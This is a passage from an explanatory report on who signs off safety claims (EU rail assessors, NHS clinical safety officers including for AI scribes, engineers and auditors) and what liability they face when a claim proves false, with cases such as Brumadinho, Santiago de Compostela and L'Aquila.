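- whether it adds to other recent changes that seemed insignificant separately

The company proposing a change decides alone whether the change is significant. If it concludes that the change is not significant, it applies its own safety method and records its reasons, and the regulation requires no independent assessment. Cab signalling would count as significant on almost any reading, since a failure could cause trains to collide at speed.

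The proposer then defines the system, identifies the hazards and decides how to show that each risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. A 2015 amendment sets numerical targets for the third method. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most one such failure in a billion operating hours. With 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year, that allows one failure in 200 years across the fleet. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is a hundred times looser.

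The proposer keeps a hazard record as it works. If the record includes "display shows a higher speed limit than the track allows", that entry must lead to a safety requirement, and later to evidence that the equipment meets that requirement.

An assessment body examines this work. The proposer normally appoints and pays the body, and the European Commission's regulation calls for the appointment to come early enough for the assessor to follow the process. The assessor needs accreditation or official recognition, and the regulation has separate articles on independent assessment, accreditation and the validity of recognition. The body may be a department of the proposer's company if it is independent of the people making the change.

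The assessor studies the change, checks how the proposer managed safety and quality, and judges whether the process and its results are suitable, but does not redo the design or take over the risk assessment. It then gives the proposer a safety assessment report that defines the scope and limits of the review, lists any failures to comply, and gives recommendations and conclusions. For the cab displays, the assessor might conclude that the hazard record was sound except that nobody had considered a driver moving from an old line to a new one.

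The proposer may reject the assessor's conclusion, but it must justify and document the disagreement. It then declares in writing that all identified hazards and associated risks "are controlled to an acceptable level". The assessor does not sign this declaration or share responsibility for running the line. If a railway and its assessor both miss a hazard that later causes two trains to collide, the railway cannot claim that the assessor approved the system, because approving it was never the assessor's task.

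The railway sometimes needs more than the declaration to open the line. Some changes need only the proposer's own acceptance, but others, such as a new type of train, also need authorisation from a public authority. If the authority receives a favourable report, it cannot demand further risk analysis unless it can show a substantial safety risk, even though the report is only an opinion addressed to the company that paid for it.

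An accreditation or recognition body can restrict, suspend or withdraw an assessor's status if the assessor stops meeting the criteria, and recognition lasts at most five years. These sanctions apply to the assessment body as an organisation. The regulation likewise places the duty to declare on the proposer, usually a company, and lets it decide who signs. The declaration therefore identifies the responsible railway but may reveal little about which engineer was responsible. Prosecutors can still charge individuals under national criminal law. In Spain, they put a former railway safety director on trial along with the driver after the 2013 derailment at Santiago de Compostela.

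### The clinician who approves health software

Software can harm patients without physical contact. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. After a coding error was discovered, clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients whose scores were wrong.

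In England, two standards govern clinical risk from health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital, general practice or other organisation that uses the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician trained in clinical risk management and currently registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council (GMC) for doctors or the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses.

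Both organisations go through similar steps. Staff ask what could go wrong with each function and enter the answers in a hazard log. For example, a prescribing system might show one patient's allergies on another patient's record. The log would describe how this could injure someone, list controls such as displaying the patient's name and date of birth on every screen, and rate the remaining risk. The clinical safety case is the argument, based on this evidence, that the system is safe to release, and a report summarises it. The safety officer oversees the process and approves the documents.

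The manufacturer's safety case can serve every customer, but each organisation using the software must write its own. A hospital where doctors share computers in a busy emergency department may face hazards that the manufacturer never considered. The hospital also depends on the manufacturer's report, which DCB0129 only requires the manufacturer to "make available". Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) describes hospitals that have to find out for themselves that a new release is coming and then ask for the revised safety case. Safehand sells clinical safety consultancy, so it sees such problems at first hand but also has a commercial interest in the standards.

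The manufacturer or care organisation chooses and pays the clinical safety officer. The NHS's *Clinical safety* guidance tells software makers to "nominate, or hire" one. The officer may come from an outside firm such as Safehand, which advertises in *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?* that it represents more than 160 manufacturers and healthcare organisations. The organisation can replace its officer, and an officer whose professional registration lapses or ends no longer qualifies for the role.

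The approval supports a decision to release or use the software, but other approvals may still be needed. Some suppliers of general practice systems must submit their safety documents to NHS England's clinical safety group, which then issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. No central body checks most software in this way.

### What the registration adds

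A clinical safety officer has a professional registration to lose. Safehand's clinicians write that requiring a registered clinician's approval brings "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes them think hard about a product whose risks look too high. This is plausible, but the evidence is testimony from people who do the job rather than a measurement of the effect.

The standards require registration with an "appropriate professional body" but are vague about which bodies count. Safehand points out that a doctor could satisfy that wording by belonging to the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, without being on the GMC's register. Unlike the association, the GMC can stop a doctor from practising, and NHS England told Safehand that it meant bodies with that power. NHS England has also indicated that it accepts foreign registration, so a clinician who cannot practise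 in Britain, and whom no British regulator can discipline, may approve software for British patients.

The officer does not take over responsibility from the organisation. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* says the officer "is not personally accountable for clinical safety", because accountability sits with top management. That goes too far if accountability means a duty to explain a judgement, as it does here. An employer, a coroner or a professional regulator can surely ask an officer why they approved a hazard log. Safehand's claim is more convincing as a statement about who owns the risk. NHS England likewise tells general practices that they remain responsible for operating digital tools safely even if a regional health board has helped with the assessment.

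### How often anyone approves the software

Many NHS organisations cannot show that they follow the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025, and 204 replied. The organisations that gave figures reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital health tools, counting each product once for every organisation that used it. Where assurance data existed, 17.3 percent of deployments had safety case reports under both standards, and 70.1 percent had no documented assurance. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools had both reports.

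Some of this gap may reflect missing records rather than missing safety work. Organisations also seem to have counted very different things, since one NHS provider reported 3 tools and another 1,115. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but even after generous corrections, there would be many tools that no clinical safety officer is known to have approved. No central body monitors compliance, so sign-off can affect only the products that somebody submits for it.

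The legal duty is also weaker than "mandatory" suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since replaced this with a duty to comply, in force from July 2025, which can cover IT suppliers from February 2026. But the existing versions of the two standards date from 2018 and still carry the older duty. NHS England expects future versions to use the stronger powers.

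### Clinical safety officers and AI

Clinical safety officers already have to assess generative AI, including "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Such a tool might turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain", or leave out a drug the patient mentioned. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells adopters to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. It also warns that products built on large language models may acquire new functions unintentionally or through users' instructions. An officer might therefore approve a tool for writing notes that doctors later use for diagnosis.

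Medical device law may not cover scribes that only summarise consultations or draft notes for review. According to a summary by SSLMCs, a group of committees representing general practitioners, NHS England told practices in June 2025 that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device status, and that the deploying organisation or the individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product. On 29 July 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2026), instead said that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those meant to support diagnosis or to place orders without review are.

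The law firm Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* notes that DCB0129 applies either way. For a simple scribe, the safety officer's approval may therefore be one of the few formal clinical safety checks before doctors start using it. The safety case must also cover a product whose behaviour may change after the officer signs, and NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address AI.

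NHS England held 11 focus groups on the digital clinical safety standards between January and July 2025. All of the groups wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and all identified gaps, including AI. NHS England then consulted the public from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether to keep the requirement for a safety officer, whether experienced people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to take the role, and whether to extend the guidance to AI.

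Opening the role would let organisations appoint software safety engineers, who may understand better than a nurse or a surgeon how an AI product fails. It would also remove the threat of being struck off, unless the engineer belonged to another profession that can strike off its members. Under one option in the questionnaire, a registered professional would still supervise, but might end up vouching for technical work they could not judge.

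NHS England planned to publish a response to the consultation before revising the standards. On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The commission preferred checks throughout a product's life to a single assessment before sale. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendations did not immediately change the law.

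### The regimes beside the engineer's seal

In all four regimes, an organisation that wants the work to go ahead usually pays the signatory. The regimes differ more in who can remove the signatory and in how much the signature authorises.

| | Engineer's seal (US) | Aviation designee (US) | Rail assessment body (EU) | Clinical safety officer (England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | State board licenses; employer or client engages | FAA appoints a DER; company selects an ODA unit member and FAA approves | Normally the proposer, from accredited or recognised bodies | Manufacturer or care organisation |
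| Who pays | Employer or client | Manufacturer or client | Normally the proposer | Manufacturer or care organisation |
| What the signatory signs | Designs prepared or supervised by the engineer | A finding that data or a product meets airworthiness rules | A report on the proposer's risk management; the proposer signs the declaration | Approval of the safety case and hazard log |
| What it permits | Officials can accept the design | Use of the approved data, or another step the FAA has delegated | Proposer can make its declaration; some changes also need authorisation | Organisation can decide to release or use the software |
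| Who stays responsible | The engineer and the firm | The company for its design; the designee for the finding | The proposer for the change; the assessor for its report | The organisation for the risk; the officer for professional conduct |
| How it ends | Board suspends or revokes the licence after a hearing | FAA withdraws the delegation for any reason, or the job ends | Accreditation or recognition lapses or is withdrawn | Employer replaces the officer, or registration ends |

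## What can happen to a signatory when the claim proves false?

When a safety claim proves false, people who suffered losses because of it may sue the signatory for negligence. These suits are difficult because courts ask who was entitled to rely on the signature and for what purpose. The state occasionally prosecutes, but it usually has to show that the signatory did something worse than make a mistake. A licensing board may also revoke the signatory's licence, though this doesn't compensate the victims.

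### The four steps of a negligence claim

Suppose an engineer certifies a fairground ride for the summer, and in July a bolt snaps and a rider breaks her back. To win damages from the engineer in England or the United States, the rider would have to prove four things on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true.

The first is that the engineer owed her a duty of care. This is usually easy to show when someone is physically hurt, because anyone who inspects a fairground ride knows that a bad inspection could injure its riders.

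She must then prove breach, which means that the inspection fell below the standard of a reasonably competent ride inspector. English courts apply the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a case about electroconvulsive therapy, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts. The House of Lords later added that the colleagues' support must stand up to logical analysis. An engineer who missed a crack in a bolt that no normal inspection would reveal did not breach the duty, even though the certificate was wrong. There was a breach if the engineer only looked up at the bolts from the ground when competent inspectors take them out and test them.

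The third step is causation. The rider must show that a proper inspection would have prevented the accident. She would fail if the operator would have opened the ride despite a bad report, or if the crack formed after the inspection was due.

The harm must also be of the kind the statement was supposed to guard against. Lord Hoffmann illustrated this with a hypothetical example in a 1996 case about property valuations. A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit, so the mountaineer goes on an expedition and is injured in a way unrelated to his knee. He would have stayed at home if the diagnosis had been correct, but the doctor is not liable, because the advice was only about the knee. This rule gives some protection to a signatory who states precisely what a certificate covers.

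Finally, a negligence claim requires a loss. An engineer who signed off on the ride without inspecting it owes no damages if it runs safely. A licensing board can discipline an engineer without proving a loss, as the Hyatt case showed.

### Who may sue over a statement?

Courts are much stricter about the first step when a false statement costs people money without injuring anyone. A faulty bolt can only hurt people near the ride, but a certificate can be copied, and any number of strangers may rely on it when they invest or lend.

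In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and had invented some of the debts it claimed customers owed it. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money, lost it when Stern collapsed, and sued the accountants in New York.

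In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against a company's auditors. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that overlooking a single forgery could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Such liability could ruin a firm that had charged a modest fee.

But the court ordered a new trial on the claim of fraud. The accountants had certified, as a matter of their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. If they had no such knowledge, or did not genuinely believe what they certified, they could be liable even to lenders they had never heard of. Gross carelessness could be evidence of this. So a signatory who falsely claims to have checked something loses much of the protection that *Ultramares* offers.

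In England, the House of Lords slightly expanded liability in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), holding that a person with special skill who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it, even without a contract. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to take on debts for a client called Easipower and asked, through its own bank, whether Easipower was creditworthy. Easipower's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference free of charge. Easipower failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The agency still lost its case, because Heller's letter said the reference was given "without responsibility".

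*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) set a limit on that duty. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It claimed that Fidelity's audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when the company had really lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. Parliament requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, but Caparo had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. To sue over a statement, a claimant generally has to show that its maker knew who would receive it, what transaction they had in mind, and that they would probably rely on it without checking for themselves. The loss must also be foreseeable, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

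Many American states let somewhat more people sue than New York does. They allow claims from a limited group of people whom the signatory knew the client intended to influence, even if the signatory did not know their names.

These limits matter less when someone is physically injured. Fifteen years before *Ultramares*, Cardozo wrote the opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick*, which let a motorist sue a car manufacturer over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. English courts have applied similar reasoning to certificates. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had approved a home-built light aircraft that then crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association that issued the certificate owed the passenger a duty of care, even though he had no contract with either.

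Damage to property falls somewhere between the two. A surveyor for a ship classification society, a private body that inspects and grades vessels, let a cracked cargo ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank within days. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo, partly because international rules already divided such losses between cargo owners and shipowners. The judges would have been much less likely to rule this way if the family of a drowned sailor had brought the claim.

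A person who signs off on the safety of a bridge or an aircraft is therefore more exposed to liability than an auditor. Courts do not usually reject claims for physical injury because the people who could be hurt are strangers to the signatory, even if there could be thousands of them.

### What protects the individual?

Most signatories are employees, and their employer is their best protection. An employer is liable for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their work, so claimants normally sue the company, which has more money and an insurance policy. California also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur directly in doing their jobs. In England, however, the House of Lords held in 1957 that an employer could recover damages from the careless employee, though insurers have since generally agreed not to pursue such claims.

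This protection lasts only as long as the employer and its policy do. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a valuation of a house and missed serious defects. By the time the buyer sued, the owner of the surveyor's firm was bankrupt and the firm's insurance had been cancelled. The Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable to the buyer, who had not been his client. He was on a salary, had no share of the profits, and had no control over whether the firm kept up its insurance.

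Contracts can also limit liability. An engineering firm and its client may agree to cap the firm's liability at its fee or a fixed sum. Florida also lets a design firm's contract exclude claims against individual employees, provided that the contract displays a prominent notice and the firm carries any insurance the contract requires. This exclusion covers only economic loss, not personal injuries. A firm's contract with a bridge owner cannot limit what the firm owes a driver passing under the bridge, because the driver never agreed to it. In England, a 1977 statute prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

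Some signatories, such as FAA engineers but not private designees, have immunity. Expert witnesses in England also had it until the Supreme Court removed it in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A psychologist in an injury case had signed a joint statement with the other side's expert that badly damaged her own client's claim. She later said the statement did not reflect what she had agreed on the telephone and she had felt under pressure to sign. The judges decided that her client could sue her, and were not persuaded that experts would refuse to give evidence without immunity.

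None of these arrangements protects a signatory from prosecution. An employer may pay the lawyers, but it cannot serve the sentence.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

Even a claimant who wins may collect little. Suppose that a careless safety certificate leads to $1 billion of harm. The signatory owns $2 million and has an insurance policy that pays up to $10 million. If the insurer pays in full and the signatory gives up everything, the victims receive:

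$2 million + $10 million = $12 million, or 1.2 percent of $1 billion.

If 1,000 people had each lost $1 million, each would get $12,000. They might get less, since many insurance policies deduct the cost of defending the claim from the limit, and the law lets a bankrupt signatory keep some property. At least $988 million of the losses would go unpaid unless someone else covered them.

A person is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 article "The Judgment Proof Problem" is mainly about how this affects behaviour before an accident. The threat of damages encourages people to take care because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Someone who could never pay more than $2 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $2 million one.

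Suppose, for example, that another month of testing would cost the signatory $50,000 and cut the risk of disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average this would prevent $1 million of harm, so the testing is well worth doing. But even if a court would treat skipping it as negligent, a signatory who skips it runs a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 million, an average loss of $4,000. Spending $50,000 to avoid that loss makes no financial sense for the signatory.

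Under a negligence rule, a signatory without insurance would need at least $25 million to lose before the test was worth paying for. Under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were, that figure would be $50 million, because even after the test there would still be a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. This illustrates one of Shavell's results, that a negligence rule keeps people of limited means careful in some cases where strict liability does not, because taking care removes their liability. Under either rule, the test would not be worth paying for to a person with $2 million.

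Insurance gives victims more money but does not solve the problem by itself. An insurer whose policy has a $10 million limit has a financial reason to prevent only the first $10 million of harm. In the example, if the signatory skipped the test, the insurer and the signatory together would expect to lose $24,000, still less than the cost of the test.

Real signatories also care about their reputation and about other people's lives, so the model understates how careful they are. It still shows that making individuals pay damages is a poor way to deter very large harms. The usual alternatives are to hold a wealthier employer liable, require more insurance, regulate the work in advance, or threaten penalties other than damages. The litigation over the Brumadinho dam involves both a wealthy company and the threat of prison.

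### The Brumadinho stability declaration

Just after midday on 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen directly below and killed 270 people. Families count 272 victims because two of the women were pregnant.

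Twice a year, mining companies in Brazil must give the national mining agency a specialist auditor's declaration that each dam is stable. They must stop operations at any dam without one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a Munich-based testing and certification company, declared the Brumadinho dam stable in September 2018.

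The dam's certification relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the strength of the dam divided by the load pushing it towards failure. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of collapse, so 1.09 leaves a margin of 9 percent if the engineers estimated the strength correctly.

Prosecutors in Minas Gerais allege that the declaration was false and that the people responsible knew the dam was unstable. They say internal emails from May 2018 show TÜV SÜD staff giving in to pressure from Vale. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a campaign group, has supported a criminal complaint against a TÜV SÜD employee. Its factsheet, *Dammbruch von Brumadinho*, reports that several other auditors had refused to certify the dam. It says the emails suggest that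 TÜV SÜD's staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too, and that criminal investigators concluded that the subsidiary then lowered its standards until the dam passed.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that government inspectors found no safety problem in November 2018. The parent company also told Estado de Minas, for *Brumadinho* (2026), that qualified engineers in Brazil had drawn up the declarations and that it had no part in issuing them.

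In February 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD, along with two companies, over the Brumadinho dam collapse. The individuals face 270 counts of aggravated homicide and environmental charges, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. The homicide charges allege *dolo eventual*, a form of intent in which a person foresees that someone may die and accepts the risk. An engineer who honestly but carelessly believed the dam would hold would not have had this intent.

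The case then stalled for almost three years while courts argued over whether state or federal judges should hear it. Federal hearings began on 23 February 2026. Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*, reported that they would run until May 2027, after which the judge could send the case to a jury. The court's later timetable, TRF6's *Testemunhas agosto de 2026 à setembro de 2027*, extends the hearings past May. It schedules the judge's questioning of the defendants between 7 June and 3 September 2027, starting with Vale's managers and ending with the two companies.

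Two rulings in 2026 kept defendants in the Brumadinho case. On 7 April, the Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts, reversed a regional court's dismissal of the charges against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). The regional court had cited a lack of evidence that he was involved.

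On 16 June the same court refused to end the case against three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale. Prosecutors originally blamed liquefaction, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid, without identifying the trigger. A federal police report later identified it as drilling that injected water into the dam. The engineers argued that the accusation now differed from the one in the indictment. The judges unanimously rejected this argument. They said that long neglect and a final trigger could both have contributed to the collapse, and that the trial court should settle the technical dispute.

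The cause of the collapse matters in the German civil case too. Último Segundo reports that 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million in total. They argue that if the auditors had refused the certificate, the authorities would have evacuated people, restricted the mine and warned the public. On that argument, it hardly matters why the dam gave way, because fewer people would have been in its path. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has established a causal link between the certificate and the collapse. At a hearing in 2021, one of its lawyers suggested that blasting had probably caused it, according to Der Spiegel's *Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

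The Munich court follows German procedure but must apply Brazilian law, and in May 2026 it held a three-day hearing on what that law requires. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the hearing covered when companies are liable for environmental disasters. The judges also want a geotechnics professor to assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

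The court scheduled more hearings on 2, 3 and 10 December for two Brazilian engineers and a German one. Much of the questioning has been about whether the parent company was involved. The claimants' lawyers contend that Brazilian staff had doubts, showed the German engineer a presentation in May 2018, and then went ahead with certification. The first witness, who is also a defendant in Brazil, testified that colleagues saw the German engineer as a kind of superior, according to finanzen.at's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (2026). But Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports that a Brazilian engineer denied discussing technical questions with the German engineer. The court is not expected to rule before 2027.

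German prosecutors have separately been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the one charged in Brazil. As of 1 December 2026, they had not decided whether to charge him, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, and the limitation period runs out in January 2029. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

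Almost eight years after the collapse, no court has convicted anyone over it. The companies have paid or lost more than the individuals. Vale agreed in 2021 to a settlement worth about €5.8 billion, and the Superior Court of Justice has upheld a fine of 86 million reais against it for withholding information about the dam's stability, Brasil de Fato reports. A Brazilian court has banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country. The engineers have been defendants for most of that time, which is a heavy penalty for any who turn out to be innocent.

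### The Santiago de Compostela derailment

The Spanish case has gone further. On 24 July 2013, a fast train entered a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela, at more than twice the 80 km/h speed limit. About 80 people died. The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone to the train's guard about a later stop and lost track of where he was.

Much of the line, but not the curve, had ERTMS, a European system that monitors a train's speed and brakes automatically if it is too fast. The ERTMS equipment on board this type of train had also been switched off since June 2012 because faults kept causing delays. The train was running on an older Spanish system, ASFA, which had no trackside equipment at the curve to enforce the lower limit. After a long stretch at 200 km/h, slowing for a curve built for less than half that speed depended entirely on the driver's attention.

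The signatory was Andrés Cortabitarte, head of traffic safety at Adif, the public company that manages Spain's railway tracks. He signed the line's safety certificate on 7 December 2011 and later authorised disconnecting ERTMS on the trains. Nobody at Adif had done a risk assessment specifically for the curve.

On 26 July 2024, Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both men and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. According to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024), she found that Cortabitarte's job was to guarantee that the new railway was safe. She also found that he had told the ministry the line was ready although contractors had identified the curve as a derailment risk. She found it incomprehensible that a line with such an advanced system was missing it at a place that so obviously needed it.

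The provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte on 23 January 2026, by two votes to one, and upheld the driver's sentence. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, describes three reasons for the acquittal. The majority held that no Spanish or EU rule clearly required an extra risk study in 2011, that Cortabitarte had followed the normal procedure for bringing a line into service, and that the rules of the time allowed the railway to leave the risk of excessive speed at that curve to the driver.

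The second reason was causation. Spanish criminal law required near-certainty that a risk study would have led Adif to install the missing protection and so prevented the crash. Several experts had testified that ERTMS would have stopped the train, but Adif might have done the study and still decided that the driver and the signs were enough. The judges also refused to use hindsight from the crash to decide what Cortabitarte should have foreseen in 2011.

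The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, thought that European technical standards had already required a risk assessment before the line opened. In her view, Cortabitarte signed the certificate without checking that the line complied and left the whole burden on the driver.

All three judges therefore asked whether he had skipped something the rules required. The majority's answer is hard on the victims, because engineers had warned before the line opened against running these trains without ERTMS. It is fair to expect a safety director who knows of such a warning to look into it, whether or not a regulation requires it. If he doesn't, his employer can dismiss him and a civil court can award damages, but the majority wanted a clearer duty before it would uphold a prison sentence.

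Bustos reports that the acquittal is final because the case began before a 2015 reform that widened the right of appeal. A final judgment can still be challenged in Spain's Constitutional Court, but only over a breach of fundamental rights.

### Being wrong and departing from known method

In both cases, prosecutors objected to how the signatory reached the conclusion, and did not argue that the signatory was guilty simply because the dam broke or the train derailed. In Brazil they allege that engineers knew the dam was unsafe and adjusted the standard to produce the answer Vale wanted. In Spain they argued that the safety director had left out a necessary study.

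People often cite the L'Aquila earthquake trial as the opposite case, in which a court jailed experts for failing to predict a disaster. On 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city, six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a civil protection agency official, attended an expert meeting there. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

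The judge blamed them for a superficial risk assessment that had falsely reassured residents. He said explicitly that he was not punishing them for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Relatives testified that people who used to spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor had stayed in bed because of what the experts were reported to have said.

An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, with a suspended two-year sentence. He had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, a claim seismology did not support. The scientists had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. This was a fair account of what was known, and they were acquitted even though a large earthquake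 struck within a week. Their ordeal still lasted years, and experts deciding whether to speak in public may give more weight to the original convictions than to the acquittals.

A recent Brazilian judgment supports the same distinction, though less clearly. Another tailings dam, at Mariana, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. On 3 September 2026, an appeal court convicted the mining company Samarco and three of its former managers, sentencing the managers to between seven and nine years. It upheld the acquittal of an outside consultancy, VOGBR, and its senior engineer, according to Gazeta's *Justiça condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes por tragédia em Mariana (MG)*. A lawyer for the victims reads the convictions as a finding that the managers knew of the risk and ignored warnings. Both sides can still appeal, and prosecutors say they will study why the court cleared the consultancy. It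 is therefore too early to conclude that outside consultants are less likely to be convicted than the managers who run a dam.

The distinction should reassure a careful signatory, but it has two weaknesses. First, prosecutors generally get involved after people have died, when the missing study looks far more important than it did at signing. The Spanish judges tried to correct for this and still split two to one. Second, the distinction requires a known method against which to judge the signatory's work. An engineer can compare a dam's safety factor with an accepted minimum, and seismologists can say which statements their science supports. In a field without a settled method, such as software, a court may have to acquit even careless signatories.

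## Does a personal signature make safety judgements better?

Supporters of personal sign-off usually rely on the claim that people whose names and livelihoods are at stake will check more, report problems sooner and refuse to sign more often. Victims may deserve compensation and liars may deserve punishment whether or not this is true, but a signature can prevent an accident only if it changes what people do before they sign.

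The claim is hard to test on bridges or aircraft, because failures are rare and almost every comparable engineer already has to sign. Financial auditing offers better evidence. Several countries began to identify the lead auditor, or "engagement partner", on a fixed date, and thousands of companies publish accounts, so researchers can compare audits from before and after that date. The auditor's statement also resembles a safety claim, because it is an opinion, meant for others to rely on, that the accounts contain no error big enough to mislead readers.

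### When British auditors began to sign by name

For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, British law required the lead auditor to sign the audit report personally. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts in the year before the change with their accounts in the first year after it. It made the same comparison for matched companies in the United States and other European countries, where the rule had not changed.

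Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so the researchers used several substitutes, mainly abnormal accruals. An accrual is an accounting adjustment such as recording a sale in December, when the goods are delivered, even though the customer pays in February. Managers can exaggerate these adjustments to improve their figures, so researchers estimate what accruals a company would normally have and treat the rest as abnormal, which is a warning sign but not proof of manipulation.

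After the rule came in, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 relative to comparison companies, in a sample of 2,104 observations. Researchers normally measure accruals as a share of assets, so a company with £100 million in assets would have had about £4 million less in unexplained adjustments. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold that managers might have been aiming for. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they decline to give the accounts a clean opinion, the nearest thing in auditing to refusing to sign off. Audit fees also rose. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, also found that the information available to British financial analysts improved, partly because of better audits.

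Carcello and Li, quoted in Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, explain why a signature might have these effects. An accountable partner may do more work, look for more persuasive evidence, think harder about it and report more cautiously. They cite experiments on auditors that support parts of this explanation. In one, by Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000), accountable auditors performed better because they examined a wider range of evidence, not because they did more of the same tests. In another, Tan and Kao (1999) found that accountability helped only auditors who had enough knowledge and problem-solving ability for the task.

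The British study's timing is a weakness because the first signed reports covered the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones, which went through the same crisis, reduces this problem unless the crisis changed British auditing more than auditing elsewhere.

### When American auditors were merely named

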